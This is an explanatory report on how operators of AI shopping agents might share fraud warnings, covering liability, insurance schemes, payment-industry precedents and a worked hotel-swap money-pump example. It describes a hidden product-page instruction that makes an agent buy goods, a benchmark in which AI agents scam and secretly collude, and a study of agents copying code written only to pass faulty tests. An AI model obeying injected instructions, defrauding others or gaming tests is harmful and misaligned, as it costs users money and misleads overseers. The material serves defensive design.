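On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published principles for purchases by AI agents in a paper called *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) quotes the banks' complaint of "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" when things go wrong, and reports their complaint that disputes leave out some of the parties involved. According to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026), the banks want liability to reflect where risks and errors enter the process, and they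 want records of the customer's identity, instructions and intent. The principles are voluntary and have no timetable, though the banks plan a further paper on how to apply them, according to The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles*.

The banks have an interest in this principle because it could move some of their losses to the firms that provide agents. It still seems fair, but it is harder to apply than the chip rule. Suppose a hidden instruction on a product page makes Maria's agent buy $100 shoes that never arrive. The seller wrote the instruction, the model obeyed it, the agent's software passed the page to the model without checking it, and Maria set a $100 limit without requiring the agent to ask for her approval. Each party could argue that another was at fault, and no test is as simple as checking for a chip reader.

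An issuer could avoid the argument over who pays by promising to refund its cardholders whenever an agent makes a mistake. Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?* says American Express set a precedent on liability for agent purchases. Such a guarantee would give customers a reason to report bad purchases, and the issuer would learn which sellers and agents cause them, but it could also attract thieves. The same article says that when Apple Pay launched in 2014, its tokens were secure, but criminals loaded stolen identity data onto genuine devices.

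### Three schemes for operators

A consortium of agent operators could write its own rules. To compare three possible schemes, suppose an agent loses $100 to a fake shop. Reporting the loss costs the operator $2, and the warning saves other members $300. The operator can also buy a checking service for $3 a month, which lowers its monthly chance of such a loss from 10% to 5% and so prevents an average of $5 in losses a month.

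| Scheme | Operator's gain from reporting | Operator's monthly saving from the $3 service |
|---|---|---|
| Each operator bears its own losses | −$2 | $5 |
| The seller's sponsor pays half | $48 | $2.50 |
| Mutual insurance refunds 80% | $78 | $1 |

The schemes that reward reporting most give operators the least reason to be careful.

**Each operator bears its own losses.** This is roughly how stablecoin payments work today. The operator buys the checking service because it saves more than it costs, but has no reason to report, so in the two-bank model everyone withholds. The consortium would have to rely on goodwill or a duty to contribute, even though a $2 report is worth $300 to the other members.

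**The seller's sponsor pays half.** A sponsor is a firm that brings sellers into a market and can remove them, as an acquirer does for shops. The operator reports the loss to claim its $50, and the sponsor loses money on every dishonest seller it keeps. But the operator stops buying the checking service, because the service would save it only $2.50 a month. On a $3 loss to the hotel dealer, the operator can claim only $1.50, so a report that costs $2 to file isn't worthwhile unless software can file it for less than $1.50.

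The split also allows a fraud that would be harder to commit between banks. A cheat could have his agent pay $100 to his own fake shop, then claim $50 from the sponsor while keeping the $100. He could repeat this with a new wallet, since a wallet is much easier to replace than a bank account. The sponsor could prevent this by taking a $50 deposit from each seller and paying the claim out of it, so the cheat would gain nothing.

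A sponsor that pays for losses may also refuse honest newcomers. Some people in the British payments industry worry that firms will drop higher-risk customers for the same reason. Many sellers that take stablecoins have no sponsor, so there is nobody to charge for a loss.

Under mutual insurance, members pay premiums into a pool that refunds 80% of each proven loss. A member with a 10% monthly chance of losing $100 has to pay about $8 a month. The pool covers sellers without a sponsor, and it can withhold the refund until the operator has sent a full report.

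Sharing losses through the pool doesn't give members enough reason to report tricks that cost them nothing. Suppose an operator's agent spots the fake shop and loses nothing. A warning would save the pool $240, but with 1,000 members, the operator's share of that saving is only 24 cents. The pool could pay a few dollars for such reports, which neither of the other schemes has the money to do. To avoid paying for invented tricks, it should pay only if the trick works when the consortium replays it on a test agent.

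The main weakness is carelessness, since the operator bears only $20 of a $100 loss. Raising premiums after a claim would encourage care but discourage reporting. If a claim adds $1 to the monthly premium for a year, reporting costs $14 in total, so an operator won't report a loss below about $17. Drivers often pay for small dents themselves for the same reason.

A better premium would depend on precautions that the consortium can check. The $3 service saves the operator only $1 a month, so a discount of just over $2 would make it worth buying. The pool can afford this because the service cuts its refunds by $4 a month per member. The discount doesn't depend on the operator's claims, so it gives nobody a reason to hide a loss.

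Many agents could also fall for the same trick at once. If 300 of the 1,000 members use the same model and each loses $100 in one afternoon, the pool owes $24,000, or three months of premiums. The pool would need reserves, and perhaps higher premiums for operators who use the most popular models. Regulators might also treat it as an insurer and require a licence.

A consortium could combine insurance with a sponsor's share. The operator would file one report and receive $80 from the pool. If the seller had a sponsor, the pool would collect $50 from it, reducing the pool's cost to $30. If every seller had a sponsor, the premium would fall from $8 a month to $3.

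## Who may join and what members owe each other

An insurance pool spends its members' money, and a shared list can ruin a seller that did nothing wrong. A consortium therefore needs rules about who may join, what members must contribute and what happens to a member that cheats. Payment consortia have written such rules, which vary a lot.

### Four sets of rules

Cifas's *National Fraud Database Principles* sets out the rules for the British database that Owen, the money mule, ended up in. The first is reciprocity, meaning a member must contribute its own cases to use everyone else's. It must also file every person in a case who meets Cifas's standard of proof. Members file innocent people too, to protect them. If a thief applies for a loan in Daniel's name, the lender records Daniel as a victim, so the next lender knows to be careful with applications in his name.

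Mastercard's arrangement is closer to a licence. The rulebook in Mastercard (2026) sets financial and anti-money-laundering requirements for the institutions it admits, and one institution can sponsor another as an "Affiliate". A member that breaks the rules faces charges and audits, and can lose its licence. Mastercard can also expel a member for supplying inaccurate information.

The data company LexisNexis sells access to a pool called the Digital Identity Network. Lamb, writing for LexisNexis in *Tackling the UK's Mule issue*, says members send in their customers' transactions, with tokens in place of identifying details, and flag the frauds they have confirmed. Lamb also says the network handles almost 80 billion transactions a year and includes the top 50 American banks. Members contribute transactions by using the service, but flagging a fraud takes extra effort.

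The fourth scheme, Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act (2001), legally permits financial institutions to exchange information about suspected crime. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) runs the register of participants. FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020, replaced by a new version in June 2026) tells a bank to check that the other party is registered before sharing anything.

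| | Cifas | Mastercard, for acquirers | Digital Identity Network | Section 314(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Organisations in many sectors that accept its handbook | Licensed institutions | LexisNexis's customers | Registered financial institutions with anti-money-laundering duties |
| What members contribute | Every case that meets the standard of proof | Payment messages, fraud reports and the merchants they drop for cause | Transactions and confirmed frauds | Whatever they choose |
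| Proof needed | A four-part test | A reason from Mastercard's list | "Confirmed" fraud | A reasonable basis for suspicion |
| Permitted uses | Preventing, detecting and investigating fraud and financial crime | Screening merchants, for the merchant list | Judging risk at application, login and payment | Spotting and reporting crime, decisions about accounts and payments, legal compliance |
| Checks and penalties | A compliance process | Audits, charges, expulsion | The vendor's contract | Loss of legal protection |
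| Cost | Annual subscription | Network fees and charges | A commercial price | Registration, plus any cost of a shared service |

Members' influence over the rules varies too. Mastercard and LexisNexis set the terms for their customers, although a Mastercard member can ask for a review of a penalty. Under section 314(b), institutions can form their own association by signing a contract, and that contract could give each of them a vote. They may have another company run the association, even one that isn't a financial institution.

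### How much proof an entry needs

Cifas's standard of proof has four parts:

1. There are reasonable grounds to believe that somebody committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime.
2. The evidence is clear, relevant and rigorous.
3. The conduct fits one of Cifas's defined types of case.
4. The member has refused, withdrawn or ended the product because of the fraud, unless it is obliged to provide it or the person has already had the full benefit.

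Because of the fourth part, a bank usually can't warn everyone else about Owen while it keeps him as a customer.

FinCEN requires much less than Cifas. A bank needs only a reasonable basis to believe that the information relates to possible crime, and doesn't have to identify specific stolen money. The difference makes sense because a Cifas entry stays on a person's record for six years, whereas a tip under section 314(b) may only prompt another bank to check its own records. Cifas also has an Intelligence Service for information that doesn't meet the database's criteria, but a member with enough evidence for the database must file there rather than just send a tip.

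Operators of AI agents could copy both tiers. Other members' software might check a seller's price after a tip and refuse to buy after a proven entry. But the four-part test would need changes. The hotel dealer fails the first part because he committed no fraud, so the consortium would have to make exploitation a type of case, using something like the plain-offer rule. The fourth part would be too easy to pass, because a dishonest operator loses nothing when it stops buying from a rival's shop, whereas a bank that closes an account loses a customer.

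An operator can edit its own logs to support a false report, so the consortium should list a seller only if the consortium can reproduce the trick itself, or if two unrelated members with signed records report the same trick.

People need a way to get wrongful entries removed. If Bank B and Cifas both rejected Owen's challenge, he could still go to an ombudsman. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud markers* explains that the ombudsman can't hear complaints against Cifas but can hear them against the firm that filed the entry, and that the firm has 15 working days to answer, or 35 days in all if it needs longer. American merchants used to have a harder time, but Musante, a payments consultant, writes that an acquirer that puts a merchant on Mastercard's list must now give the merchant the reason code and the acquirer's ID number.

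An agent consortium could let any listed seller appeal if the seller reveals its legal owner. An honest seller that wants to clear its name would probably agree, while a fraudulent one would rather trade under a new name.

### An acquirer that answers for the shop

Even an accurate list has no record of a shop that opened yesterday. A search for Beta Coats finds no match whether it is an honest new business or the fifth shop of a thief using a false identity.

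Card networks deal with this through sponsorship. Because an acquirer has to answer for every shop it brings in, it handles a new one roughly like this:

1. The acquirer checks that Beta Coats is a genuine business. Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025), it has to keep records of the investigation.
2. It scans the shop's website and looks for transaction laundering, in which one shop secretly takes payments for another. Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?* says that this became compulsory for new merchants under rules that took full effect on 24 July 2026.
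3. If the shop is in a risky trade, such as online gambling, the acquirer registers it separately. Mastercard (2025) announced new registration fees for such merchants in several regions.
4. Once the shop is trading, the acquirer keeps watching it. Cartis Payments says that it has 72 hours to investigate warning signs such as a sharp fall in the share of payments that issuers approve.
5. If Beta Coats takes $50,000 of orders, sends nothing and disappears, the customers dispute the payments and the acquirer has to cover them. Mastercard can also charge an acquirer for poor screening.

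Suppose the acquirer earns 0.5% on each shop's sales. An honest shop that sells $50,000 a month brings in $250, so the loss from Beta Coats equals a month's earnings from 200 honest shops. The acquirer therefore has a strong reason to look closely at a shop that isn't on any list. Its decision to accept Beta Coats is useful information for everyone else, because it would lose money if it were wrong.

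Small shops often join through a payment facilitator, a company that signs up many merchants under an acquirer. This adds an intermediary, but someone with money at stake is still responsible for each shop.

Sponsorship doesn't protect a buyer from a bad deal. The shop that sold Maria's agent $95 shoes may well have had an excellent acquirer, but the acquirer had no reason to object to the price.

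### The law on sharing

A bank that tells others about a customer risks a lawsuit from that customer. Section 314(b) offers a safe harbor from liability to banks that follow its conditions. According to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026), this covers both sharing the information and not telling the customer. Banks were still wary of using it for fraud because the law is about money laundering and terrorism.

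On 12 June 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced new FinCEN guidance on fraud. Handling the proceeds of fraud can be money laundering, so a bank that suspects fraud may share what it knows. According to McDermott, it may do this while the fraud is happening and may warn a bank that has no known connection with the suspect. Sidley's *Beyond AML* lists data that banks may share, including device identification numbers, video footage, monitoring alerts and decisions to close an account. Banks still can't reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report with the government.

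If the banks in the "safe account" scam were American, Bank A could alert Bank B as soon as its customer called, and Bank B could alert Banks C and D while the money was still there. Bank B could also warn Bank E before Owen applied for an account. But section 314(b) would not require them to do any of this.

The guidance probably changed less than the announcement suggests. Pape (2026) reports in *9/11 inspired counterterrorism. Now we have counter-fraud* that, by FinCEN's count, most of the information banks share under the program already concerns fraud. Pressure from regulators may be new. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, drew their attention to the guidance on 9 July in *FinCEN Guidance on Voluntary Information Sharing* (2026). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation sent a letter the same day. Sidley thinks examiners may start asking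 whether banks' sharing procedures are fast enough.

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, welcomed the guidance but wants Congress to write the protection into law (Pape, 2026, *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*). A fact sheet gives only FinCEN's reading of the statute. Dan Stipano, a lawyer at Davis Polk, points out that no court has tested the safe harbor and that a customer can always sue over a disclosure (Davis Polk, *Dan Stipano discusses FinCEN guidance on safe harbor with American Banker*).

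In Britain, Cifas relies on "legitimate interests", a ground in data protection law that lets an organisation use personal data if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. The General Data Protection Regulation gives fraud prevention as an example. Cifas did the weighing itself and concluded that its reasons prevail. It does have some outside supervision. The Serious Crime Act 2007 lets public authorities share information with Cifas to prevent fraud, on condition that the data protection regulator can audit those arrangements. The regulator audited Cifas in 2014.

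Agent operators would fit the British approach better than the American one. FinCEN's list of eligible institutions includes banks, casinos, jewel dealers and operators of credit card systems, but not firms that run shopping agents. Every member of a 314(b) association must be an eligible institution, so a bank that joined a mixed consortium and told operators about a suspicious customer would have no safe harbor. Section 314(b) also wouldn't cover the hotel dealer, since nobody suspects him of a crime. The legitimate interests basis isn't limited to banks, but British operators would still have to argue that a legal money pump is serious enough to justify sharing someone's name.

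Operators also have less to protect themselves against, because a report about a hidden instruction can consist of a public web page and a wallet address, with no customer data. The main legal danger is a seller suing over the accusation, and operators have no safe harbor against that.

### Who belongs in an agent consortium

At least four kinds of company could claim a place.

| Candidate | What it could contribute | Why it might hold back |
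|---|---|---|
| Operator | Full logs and replays of its agent's deals | Its reports reveal its agent's weaknesses |
| Model developer | Fixes for a flaw, and perhaps patterns across many operators | Reports make its model look bad |
| Payment firm | Sellers' checked identities and the path of the money | Privacy law, and the limits of its safe harbor |
| Marketplace | Both sides' offers, and the power to remove a seller | It earns money from the sellers |

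Operators should probably be the only full members with a vote, because they bear the losses and have the most complete evidence. Other parties, such as developers and marketplaces, have data the operators need, but each has an interest in suppressing some reports. A developer might blame the operator for a flaw in the developer's model, and a marketplace might defend its best-selling shop. These parties could join as associate members that supply data and receive the reports they can act on, but have no vote on whether a report stands.

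One company may play several roles. With Instant Checkout, OpenAI both made the model and offered the shopping service. The consortium should therefore assign rights by role, and bar any member from ruling on a report about its own model, shop or customer. Cifas calls fraud a "non-competitive issue", but companies do compete on price. To comply with competition law, members should send prices only to the consortium's software and never see what other members paid.

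### What one agent can contribute

If a hobbyist's agent makes 20 purchases a month and one deal in 1,000 involves a trick, the agent will meet a trick about once every four years. A rule requiring one report a year would force the hobbyist to leave or make something up. Cifas's rule that members file the cases they find is more suitable, because a member with no cases still complies. Together, 1,000 such hobbyists would make 20,000 purchases a month and meet about 20 tricks, so their combined reports would be worth having.

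A member with nothing to report looks the same as one that never checks. The consortium could test members by using its own shop to try a harmless, known trick on their agents, refunding any money and waiting for reports. Suppose a careful member reports 90% of tricks and a careless one reports 37%, the share of money mules that British firms reported. With a pass mark of four reports in five tests, about 92% of careful members would pass, as would about 7% of careless ones.

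Hobbyists won't want to run replays or deal with auditors, so they could join through a sponsor, much as an Affiliate joins Mastercard. Maria's bank, or the company that supplies her agent software, could be the member for thousands of customers like her. It would collect logs with their permission, file the reports, and answer for any customer who abused the system. Sponsorship would also make penalties meaningful. If membership saves an average of $5 a month per agent, exclusion would cost a hobbyist $5 a month, but it would cost a sponsor with 10,000 agents $50,000 a month.

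### Keeping exploiters out

Banks worry less about thieves joining a consortium because a thief can't easily set up a bank, but thieves can still get jobs at banks. Cifas requires members to restrict access to its database. *CIFAS Data* (Wishart, 2017) describes a second database, on staff fraud, that Cifas has run since 2007.

An exploiter could set up a shopping agent in an afternoon and apply to join. A fee or the threat of expulsion wouldn't stop him if the reports were valuable enough. If he expects to take $30,000 with a trick he read about, a $500 membership fee is a small expense. The consortium therefore has to limit what a dishonest member can learn:

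- Every member, or its sponsor, proves its legal identity. Otherwise one person with 100 names gets 100 times the access.
- New members can use only the shared detector, and only on offers their agents have actually received. A few long-standing members may see full reports.
- Each purchase earns a fixed number of checks, say three. An exploiter who makes 20 purchases a month gets 60 checks, so testing 300 versions of a hidden instruction takes him five months. He could earn more checks by buying from his own fake shop, so only purchases from sponsored sellers should count.
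- Everyone who sees a full report gets a slightly different wording of the trick. If one of those wordings later appears on a product page, the consortium knows which member to question. This catches only lazy exploiters, since a careful one would reword the passage first.

Section 314(b) limits what a bank may do with shared information, and an agent consortium should set similar limits for its members. Members could use reports to screen their own agents' deals and repair their own agents, but not to try a reported trick on anyone else's agents.

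The list of flagged sellers needs less secrecy than the collection of tricks used against agents. A cheat who finds his shop on the list learns only that he needs a new name, which he would soon have guessed when agents stopped buying from him. And honest sellers listed by mistake can't correct an entry they don't know about.

### Who would vouch for a seller

When Maria's agent pays by card, the seller already has an acquirer. For stablecoin payments, the natural sponsor is a marketplace that holds the money in escrow and can remove a seller. An exchange or wallet company that has checked a seller's identity could also vouch for the seller, but most would want to be paid for taking the risk.

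Small payments may not bring in enough money to pay sponsors. The x402 payments that Ramji and colleagues studied totaled $6.1 million over six months. A sponsor earning 0.5% on all of them would have received about $30,500. If an identity check costs $5, that would pay for 6,100 checks and leave nothing to cover losses. Very small sellers would probably have to offer a deposit instead.

A cheat could also set up a marketplace that vouches for 1,000 shops of his own. Mastercard makes this difficult by licensing acquirers and setting financial requirements for them. An agent consortium would need a similar rule, such as requiring each sponsor to deposit a reserve equal to one month of sales by all the sellers it vouches for. If a sponsor's sellers took $50,000 a month and all vanished after one month, the consortium could repay the victims from the sponsor's $50,000 reserve. The consortium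 would have to hold the reserve until the period for reporting losses had ended, because some operators would discover their losses only in an audit.

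## A worked example of a consortium of agent operators

Suppose 50 travel companies form a consortium. They audit random deals, report any that break the plain-offer rule, test each other's reports through a central office, and send warnings straight to every member's software. The companies, the dealer who cheats them and the dollar figures are invented.

Each company runs an agent that books and swaps hotel rooms for business travellers. All 50 agents have the circular preferences of the hotel program. They prefer the Alder to the Birch, the Birch to the Cedar, and the Cedar to the Alder. A dealer called Harbour Rooms charges $1 for the first swap, $1 for the second and $2 for the third, which brings the agent back to the Alder. The dealer runs this $4 loop ten times an hour on each agent, always with a different traveller's booking. Each company loses $40 an hour, and no traveller has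 a reason to complain.

A company that relies on its own audits has a 1 in 48 chance of noticing in any given hour, so on average it notices after 48 hours and loses $1,920. The 50 companies together lose $96,000.

### From the first loss to the first refusal

With the consortium, an average case would run like this:

1. At 9:00, Harbour Rooms starts trading with all 50 agents.
2. At 9:58, an audit at one company, Northline Travel, picks out a loop. Northline's software puts the whole deal to a copy of the agent as a single offer: give up a room at the Alder and $4, and get a room at the Alder. The copy refuses 30 times out of 30.
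3. At 10:05, the software files a report with the dealer's wallet address, the three swaps, what the agent held before and after, and the model it runs on.
4. An analyst at the consortium tries the three swaps on a test agent, which accepts them all. She also looks for an innocent explanation, such as a traveller who changed her mind twice.
5. At 11:58, the consortium sends every member the wallet address and a new rule for the shared detector.
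6. At 12:01, Harbour Rooms offers another company's agent the Cedar for the Alder and $1. The company's software finds the wallet on the list and refuses.

Northline notices so early because any of 50 companies could notice the dealer, instead of just one. If one company needs 48 hours on average, the first of 50 needs 48/50 of an hour, or about 58 minutes. The warning goes out two hours later, so the dealer has 2.96 hours and takes 50 × $40 × 2.96 = $5,920, which is 94% less than $96,000.

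### The general formula

Let n be the number of operators, L the loss per operator per hour, T the average time an operator takes to notice on its own, and d the delay between the first discovery and the warning.

- Without sharing, the total loss is nLT.
- With sharing, it is nL(T/n + d), which equals LT + nLd.

The first part, LT, is $1,920 here, whether a company is alone or in a consortium of any size, because a bigger consortium notices sooner but has more agents losing money in the meantime. The second part, the cost of the delay, is $4,000 and grows with every new member.

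Once a consortium has a few dozen members, speed matters more than size. With 50 members, each loses $118 on average. Growing to 1,000 members would reduce that to $82, while cutting the delay to ten minutes would reduce it to $45.

The formula overstates the loss when the delay is long, since more companies will have noticed on their own by then. The exact loss is LT + (n − 1)LT(1 − e^(−d/T)).

| Delay before the warning | Simple formula | Exact formula |
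|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $2,300 | $2,200 |
| 2 hours | $5,900 | $5,800 |
| 24 hours | $49,900 | $38,900 |
| 48 hours | $97,900 | $61,400 |

Visa gives banks 60 days to report a confirmed fraud. With a delay that long, the exact loss is $96,000 and the consortium saves nothing.

The result also depends on at least one company happening to notice early. Suppose audits never catch anything on the first day, and each company notices at a random time between 24 and 72 hours. The average detection time is still 48 hours, but the first discovery comes after about 25 hours, and the total loss is $53,900. A consortium whose members all audit their logs weekly would do worse still. Members should therefore spread their audits through the day and check some deals within minutes.

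### When everyone has the same blind spot

The calculation so far assumes that the companies notice independently. But operators often buy the same software and use the same language models, so their systems tend to share flaws. If all 50 companies run the same monitor, it will probably either catch the trick at all of them or miss it at all of them. They would then all notice after 48 hours, with nobody left to warn, and lose the full $96,000.

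Between these extremes, the total depends on the number of different monitors, m. The first discovery comes after T/m hours, so the total is about nL(T/m + d).

| Different monitors among 50 companies | First discovery, on average | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 hours | $96,000 |
| 2 | 24 hours | $52,000 |
| 5 | 9.6 hours | $23,200 |
| 10 | 4.8 hours | $13,600 |
| 50 | 58 minutes | $5,920 |

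Adding a second monitor reduces the loss more than adding any later one, and the reduction doesn't depend on how many companies use it. If 49 companies use one monitor and the fiftieth uses a different one that is equally good, the loss falls by almost half. A consortium could get this benefit by running an unusual monitor of its own on a sample of members' deals. It could also discount the insurance premiums of members that use a rare one.

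More monitors also produce more false alarms. If each company's monitor wrongly accuses a seller once a month, the consortium gets 50 false reports a month, and without a check each report would cut an honest seller off from 50 customers. The analyst's two-hour check is therefore worth something, even though it costs $4,000 in this case. The consortium could get most of the benefit of a fast warning by asking members to pause trades with an accused seller after ten minutes and listing the seller only after the check. An honest seller would then lose two hours of business.

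### When a new name pays

At 12:05 the dealer opens a new wallet for two cents and returns under the name Meadow Rooms. The outcome depends on what the warning contained.

If it contains only the wallet address, the dealer switches to a new wallet and carries on. Each company stops losing money only when it notices the trick itself and repairs its own agent, so the total loss is still $96,000. Even if he needs a new wallet every time one of the 50 companies notices, the wallets cost him $1 in total.

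Listing his legal identity is better, but may not stop him. Suppose a new checked identity costs $300. If he can buy them as fast as he needs them, 50 identities cost $15,000 and he keeps $81,000. In general, a new identity is profitable if it costs less than LT + nLd, the amount he can take before the next warning. With $300 identities, even an instant warning wouldn't stop him, because he would still take $1,920 before the first company noticed.

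The consortium could instead have members let their agents pay any new seller at most $2 an hour. The dealer would then get at most $2 × 48 + 50 × $2 × 2 = $296 under each name, slightly less than the name cost him. Honest new sellers would face the same limit, which is one form of the dues that newcomers pay in markets where names are cheap.

The best warning describes the trick. The new detector rule makes a member's software compare what the agent would hold after each swap with what it held at the start. Meadow Rooms earns $1 on the first swap, but the software refuses the second because the agent would turn down the two swaps if they were offered as one.

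To make more money, he needs a new trick. Suppose he can develop one in a week on a rented copy of the model, and values that week at $2,000. With a new wallet and a two-hour delay, he takes $5,920 and makes a profit of about $3,900. If the consortium pauses trades after ten minutes, he takes about $2,250, and if he also needs a $300 identity, he loses about $50. Either measure alone would still leave him a profit. Even with both in place, he would profit from a trick that took only a day to develop.

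### Agents that warned one another

The closest experiment to this example is MAFF-Bench, from *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). It simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all AI agents. The fraudsters tried to get money from the others with scams from 28 categories, such as fake investments and invented charities. They wrote posts, won users' trust in private messages and then asked for a payment. They could also plan together in secret.

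Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B played the ordinary users, and in the main tests of defences, DeepSeek-V3 played the fraudsters. Ren and colleagues compared three defences:

- Warning labels, which the platform put on every fraudulent post halfway through the run. It also added alerts to private chats.
- Banning, in which another copy of DeepSeek-V3 read each agent's public activity, gave it a risk score, and removed those above a threshold.
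- Shared warnings. The instructions told some or all of the ordinary users to act when they were cheated or spotted an attempt, by posting a warning, for example, or messaging other users.

| Defence | Ordinary users defrauded | Private conversations with a fraudster that ended in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45.8% |
| Warning labels | 10% | 50.0% |
| Banning | 3% | 6.7% |
| Shared warnings, with every user taking part | 2% | 12.5% |

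When only half of the users took part, shared warnings did nearly as well. The travel companies would get a similar result if 25 of the 50 reported tricks but all 50 received the warnings. The first report would take about twice as long, 1.92 hours, and the total loss would rise only from $5,920 to $7,840. As with free riding by banks, this is reassuring for the consortium, but it also gives each member a reason to stay silent, since one member's silence adds little to anyone's losses.

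With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the fraudster, labels reduced the share of users defrauded only from 10% to 8%, while banning reduced it to 2%. The labels did badly even though the platform knew exactly which posts were fraudulent, which no real platform does. They came halfway through, which may have been too late for some users, and the fraudsters seem to have adapted to the alerts in private chats.

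Banning was about as effective as shared warnings, since with 100 ordinary users the difference between 3% and 2% is one agent. The monitor caught about three-quarters of the DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters and never flagged an honest user. But Ren and colleagues describe no way for a banned agent to return under a new name, which is the first thing Harbour Rooms did.

There are several other reasons not to expect a drop from 15% to 2% in a real market:

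- With no defence, 11% of users were defrauded in the main experiment and 15% in the tests of defences. The labels' apparent gain of five points is barely larger than that difference, though the gains from banning and shared warnings are much larger.
- The models date from 2024 and 2025. When DeepSeek-V3 played the ordinary users, only 1% were defrauded without any defence, so warnings had little left to prevent.
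- The money was simulated, and it cost nothing to warn others.
- Nobody tested false warnings. A fraudster could have accused honest users, or posted so many warnings that the others stopped reading them.
- The users could act on a fraud because they recognised it. Harbour Rooms' victims don't know they have lost anything, so a market with no audits would produce few warnings to share.

Fraudsters can pool information too. In a test with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, fraudsters defrauded 41% of users when they could coordinate privately and 17% when they couldn't. Thieves can tell one another which agents fall for which trick, without checking their reports as carefully as a consortium of operators must.

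### Warnings that come too late

An agent warned against a behaviour may also see evidence that the behaviour is fine. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this on agents that wrote programs in teams. Each problem had a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test, but some agents did so anyway. Agents could see their teammates' code, and in some experiments the shared record labelled the cheating code "accepted" because it had passed the automatic tests.

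An honest teammate then posted a message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule. After this warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no label on the cheat, compared with 82% if the cheat was labeled "accepted". With no label and one cheater in view, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Withdrawing the approval afterwards was less effective. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the decision, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96% without that line.

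The comparison is loose because the agents in this study were tempted to cheat, whereas the travel agents are victims, and because the programs were unlike trades. The figures above also all come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models may need no warning. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Still, the finding matters for a consortium because a dealer like Harbour Rooms will have hundreds of completed, undisputed trades by the time a warning arrives. If agents treat that record as approval, many may ignore the warning. The operator can avoid the problem by having ordinary software refuse the trade, so that the language model never weighs the warning against the dealer's record. A marketplace could also wait until an audit has sampled a new seller's first deals before marking them as successful.

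Vaid also found that showing agents the trick itself can be dangerous. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat and the record showed this, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code cheated. An agent that reads a full report about Harbour Rooms might try the loop on somebody else's agent if its instructions push it hard to make money. Reports should go to people and detectors, and be kept out of the agents' context.

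### What exists in late 2026

The Beacon Network, which tracks stolen cryptocurrency, is the warning scheme most like this one. TRM Labs, a company that traces blockchain payments, launched it in August 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *TRM Launches Industry-Wide Platform to Fight Crypto Crimes* describes how it works. An approved investigator flags an address linked to a crime, and the system spreads the label to related wallets as the money moves. When the money reaches a member, such as an exchange, the system alerts the member so it can hold the deposit before anyone withdraws it. Early members included Coinbase, PayPal, Stripe and Robinhood.

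The Block's *TRM Labs launches new service to help police seize stolen crypto* (2026) gives the company's own figures. The network has more than 200 members, which handle 80% of crypto trading volume. After a theft from the exchange Binance, the network labelled more than 26,000 addresses and followed the money through an average of ten transfers. Investigators flagged 39% of those addresses and the software found the rest. An agent consortium would need this kind of tracing to link a dealer's many wallets.

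Members have stopped more than $200 million with it so far, which is small compared with the $8.78 billion stolen in crypto hacks in 2026 up to mid-November. TRM Labs also says that members act within minutes on average, but Coin Insider's *TRM Labs Opens Stolen-Crypto Tracing to Police Worldwide* points out that this time is counted only from when the money reaches a member. In the travel example, that would leave out the 58 minutes before anyone noticed and the two hours of checking.

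Beacon saves the two hours by vetting the people who report instead of each report. Under TRM Labs' *TRM Beacon Network Participation Agreement*, an address is labeled as soon as an approved investigator flags it. An agent consortium could do the same for a few trusted members, but most of its reports would come from companies with no track record.

Crypto ISAC, which formally launched in 2024, is an information sharing and analysis centre, an industry body whose members exchange warnings about attacks. Crypto ISAC (2026) announced that Coinbase would continuously send it vetted warning signs, without customer data, in a format that members' software can use. In IT Brew's *Crypto ISAC debuts new expanded integration with Coinbase* (2026), Crypto ISAC's director, Justine Bone, says the vetting allows members to act on the data automatically. The payments company Ripple also shares email addresses,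 phone numbers and behaviour patterns linked to North Korean campaigns, according to CryptoPotato's *Ripple (XRP) Makes Important Security Announcement Regarding North Korea*. These details are harder for attackers to replace than a wallet. Ripple reasons that an attacker who fails one company's background check will apply to three more that week.

Warning schemes for AI deal mainly with attacks on software and on the companies that build models. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI systems find. A senior official quoted in Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) said it would validate and rank the flaws, help fix them, and stop companies from duplicating each other's work. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* notes that taking part is voluntary and lists liability and confidentiality among the things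 companies should consider before joining.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose an AI information sharing and analysis centre run by the US Department of Homeland Security. Its members would be the leading AI developers, data centre operators and security agencies, and they would exchange warnings about attacks such as poisoned training data. The government's AI Action Plan also calls for a centre, but its version would leave out the developers and serve critical infrastructure sectors that use AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has an agreement between developers, though Banerjee and Aarne say it lacks government members and the legal protection needed to share sensitive information. They want the department to create a safe harbor. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency and a proposed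 member of the centre, was missing from the task force in November.

| | What a report describes | Check before the warning | What members do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel companies' consortium (invented) | The trick, the wallet and the owner | The consortium repeats the trick | Refuse the trade |
| Beacon Network | Addresses linked to crime | Vetting of the investigator | Hold the deposit |
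| Crypto ISAC | Wallets, websites and people linked to attacks | Vetting of the data | Block or investigate |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws | Validation | Repair the software |
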